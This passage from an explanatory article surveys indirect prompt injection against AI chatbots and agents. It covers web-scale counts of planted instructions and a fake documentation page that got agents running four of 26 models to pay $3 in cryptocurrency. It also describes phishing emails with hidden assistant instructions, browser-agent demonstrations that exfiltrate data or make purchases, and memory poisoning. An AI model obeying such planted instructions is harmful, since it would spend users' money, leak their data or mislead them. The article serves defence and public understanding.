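Palo Alto Networks, another security company, used data from its own monitoring of the web. It describes twelve cases and gives percentages but no total. The largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% tried to make it destroy data, and 6.2% sought unauthorised payments, including one page that told the AI to send $5,000 through PayPal. (For attempts to get past content moderation, the text gives 9.5% and the chart 5.5%.)

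The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. It contained 24 injections, each instructing ad-screening software to approve the page. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a screening system in actual use.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387, with these aims:

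| Aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI's output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI tools from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

(Some instructions had more than one aim.)

At least 87% of the planted instructions were invisible to human visitors. The website's operator had placed 78.4% of them, while comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.4%. So far, a hotel planting an instruction on its own page is a more typical case than a guest planting one in a review.

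The rate of one page in 124,000 is a minimum, because the search would have missed disguised wording, most other languages, pages behind a login and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. The chance that a given summary is corrupted also depends on which pages people choose, since the most popular sites had lower rates, while job listings and shopping sites had relatively high ones.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, each in four formats. Models given a page as plain text followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8%. Closed commercial models followed it in only 5 of 800 runs across all formats. The plain-text figure may understate the danger of an instruction that reaches the model, because a plain-text copy of a page leaves out the response headers, technical information that a server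 sends ahead of the page. About half of the instructions in the survey were in these headers.

None of the four surveys identifies a victim, and they were unlikely to find one because they examined pages rather than people's conversations. AI companies are better placed to know whether users have been harmed. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", but that statement is now a year old. Microsoft has since found 31 companies planting recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the ICML trap showed that chatbots in ordinary use follow instructions in hidden text.

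### A three-dollar fraud

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns by real attackers, who had first raised their sites' search rankings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the first, a fake documentation page for a programming library. The page contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to pay the attackers $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error.

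Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running four of them. The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated it as legitimate when they had no other site to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

Real attackers set up the page, but there is no sign that they tricked an agent into paying. SC Media reports that their wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the page asked for. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits users set for agents.

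### How the risk depends on use

A chatbot that can't browse and has no connected accounts receives only what its developer and user give it. The victim of an injection is then often the company running the chatbot. Securelist recounts stories of users who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell them a car for $1, though the dealer refused to honour the sale. To reach the user, an attacker has to get them to paste something in. Microsoft warns that a prompt copied from a stranger may include an instruction to save something to memory. Users can usually see the instruction, but only if they read the whole prompt before pasting it.

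When a chatbot summarises outside pages, an attacker can influence what the user believes or buys. Palo Alto Networks found hidden text on a Costa Rican spa's website instructing AI tools to write a positive review and claim advantages over competitors. If a chatbot complied, a traveller would see what looked like an ordinary recommendation and might book a mediocre spa. In a more serious case, a page impersonating a betting company included text telling AI tools that it was the official site. If a chatbot repeated that claim, a user who trusted it could hand over a password or a deposit.

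Attackers can use a chatbot connected to email to promote their own messages. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a real phishing email that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. It looked like internal correspondence and contained a locked attachment and its password. It also contained hidden text in case the recipient overlooked the email. An assistant that followed this text would present the email as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, and the user would see what looked like the assistant's own advice to open it.

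Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed the email's instructions. The attacker would gain a stolen password or a computer infected with malware. Attackers can also target the mailbox itself, as in Radware's ShadowLeak demonstration, where nothing appeared on the screen.

Users risk the most when an agent works in their logged-in accounts, because websites treat its actions as the user's own. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) describes attacks that the security company Zenity Labs presented at the Black Hat conference in August. The user only has to ask a browser agent to sort the inbox. An instruction in one of the emails can then make the agent read private files, send data to the attacker, take over accounts or make purchases at the user's expense. A user who leaves the agent unattended might notice nothing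 until a receipt arrives or a password stops working.

Zenity's attacks were demonstrations. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another demonstration, by the security company LayerX, that affected several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas. The surveys suggest that attempts to slant an answer are far more common than attempts to steal. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,521 of the first and 13 of the second. But the surveys covered public web pages, and an attacker who wants a particular person's data would be more likely to send an email.

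### How far the usual advice helps

Checking the source protects people against impostors, but not against instructions from a genuine source. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer in China whose agent was using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large computing provider. In early December the tool began answering some ordinary queries with a long request to the agent, written in English, for the computer's login name and internet address and the agent's task and instructions.

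The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so confirming that the site was genuine would not have protected a user. He sent no data, and there is no evidence that any agent did, although the company hasn't said whether it received any. Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts.

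Distrusting links and QR codes in a chatbot's answers is more useful, because it works even if the user doesn't know that an injection took place. Someone who sees a security warning in a summary can ignore the link and open the account in the usual way. But this doesn't protect against a tracking image like the one in ChatGPhish, or a summary that leaves out every complaint. Taken too far, it also stops people from opening the sources that would expose a false answer.

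Connecting fewer accounts is the most reliable way to limit the damage, since a chatbot can't leak email from a mailbox it can't open. OpenAI suggests using the logged-out mode in its Atlas browser for jobs like holiday research, where the agent doesn't need the user's accounts. But a person who wants a summary of their inbox has to connect it, and Barracuda's phishing email was written for that situation.

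OpenAI also advises giving an agent narrow tasks. In its example, a user gives an agent the broad task of dealing with the night's emails, and one email tricks it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. A specific request makes this kind of attack harder, but OpenAI says it doesn't guarantee protection. The fake documentation page, for instance, targeted agents that had the specific task of fixing a code error, and it presented the payment as part of the fix.

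Microsoft recommends checking a chatbot's saved memories, deleting any that seem unfamiliar and clearing them periodically. This is worth doing after clicking a "Summarize with AI" button. But a planted note such as "prefers this travel site" can be hard to recognise because it looks like something the user might have said. Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That may help, but the model still has the planted note in its context window when it writes the explanation.

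Users who read confirmation requests carefully should catch a plainly wrong action, such as a $5,000 payment to a stranger, but they are less likely to catch a $3 licence fee in the middle of a programming job. In another example, from Barracuda, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. An employee could read the resulting request carefully and still approve it, because the attacker wrote the details the decision depends on. A phone call to the supplier would expose the fraud.

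### Whose problem is it?

OpenAI pays outside researchers for prompt injection reports that show a realistic attack that could expose a user's data. A slanted summary or a false warning may not qualify, which may be partly why OpenAI marked one of Permiso's reports on ChatGPhish "Not Applicable".

Researchers such as those at Permiso want companies to treat reported prompt injections as security flaws. A developer controls the interface, can inspect the text the model received and can change the product for everyone at once. Treating a report as a security flaw also makes someone responsible for handling it and often creates a public record.

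This happened in September 2026 with BragJack, an attack on the AI assistants in five browser products. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that it led to more than $20,000 in rewards and two entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Google and Microsoft issued patches. But BragJack was easier to classify because it redirected the browser's traffic, a conventional fault with a standard fix, and required the user to have already installed a malicious browser extension.

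One argument against cataloguing prompt injections is that planted instructions have no permanent fix. Google writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Attackers can reword their instructions, so a catalogue of every wording that ever worked would be little help in judging whether a product is safe, and attack success rates are more informative.

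Both sides have a point, because an attack can involve both the model and the software around it, as ChatGPhish did. When an injection sends data out, the developer can close the route it used, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak and OpenAI did after ShadowLeak. It makes sense to treat such routes as security flaws even if the model can still be manipulated. A corrupted summary fits this approach badly because its only route is the answer itself, and nobody is clearly obliged to act when users report one.

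Developers could also remove hidden elements and invisible characters before the text reaches the model, as Barracuda recommends. This should stop much of what Khodayari and colleagues found, but the most common method in Palo Alto Networks' data, at 37.8%, was to leave the instruction in plain view.

For now, companies ask a lot of users. In its post, Microsoft advises them to inspect links, prompts and memories, but also says that people who suspected manipulation "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". OpenAI compares watching an agent work on a bank's website to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. But unlike a driver, who can see the road, a person watching an agent can't see the text hidden in the page.

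It is fairer to ask users to make decisions that don't depend on seeing that text, such as which accounts to connect, how much an agent may spend and whether to pay a stranger. Even then, they need the developer to tell them what the agent could do with each account.
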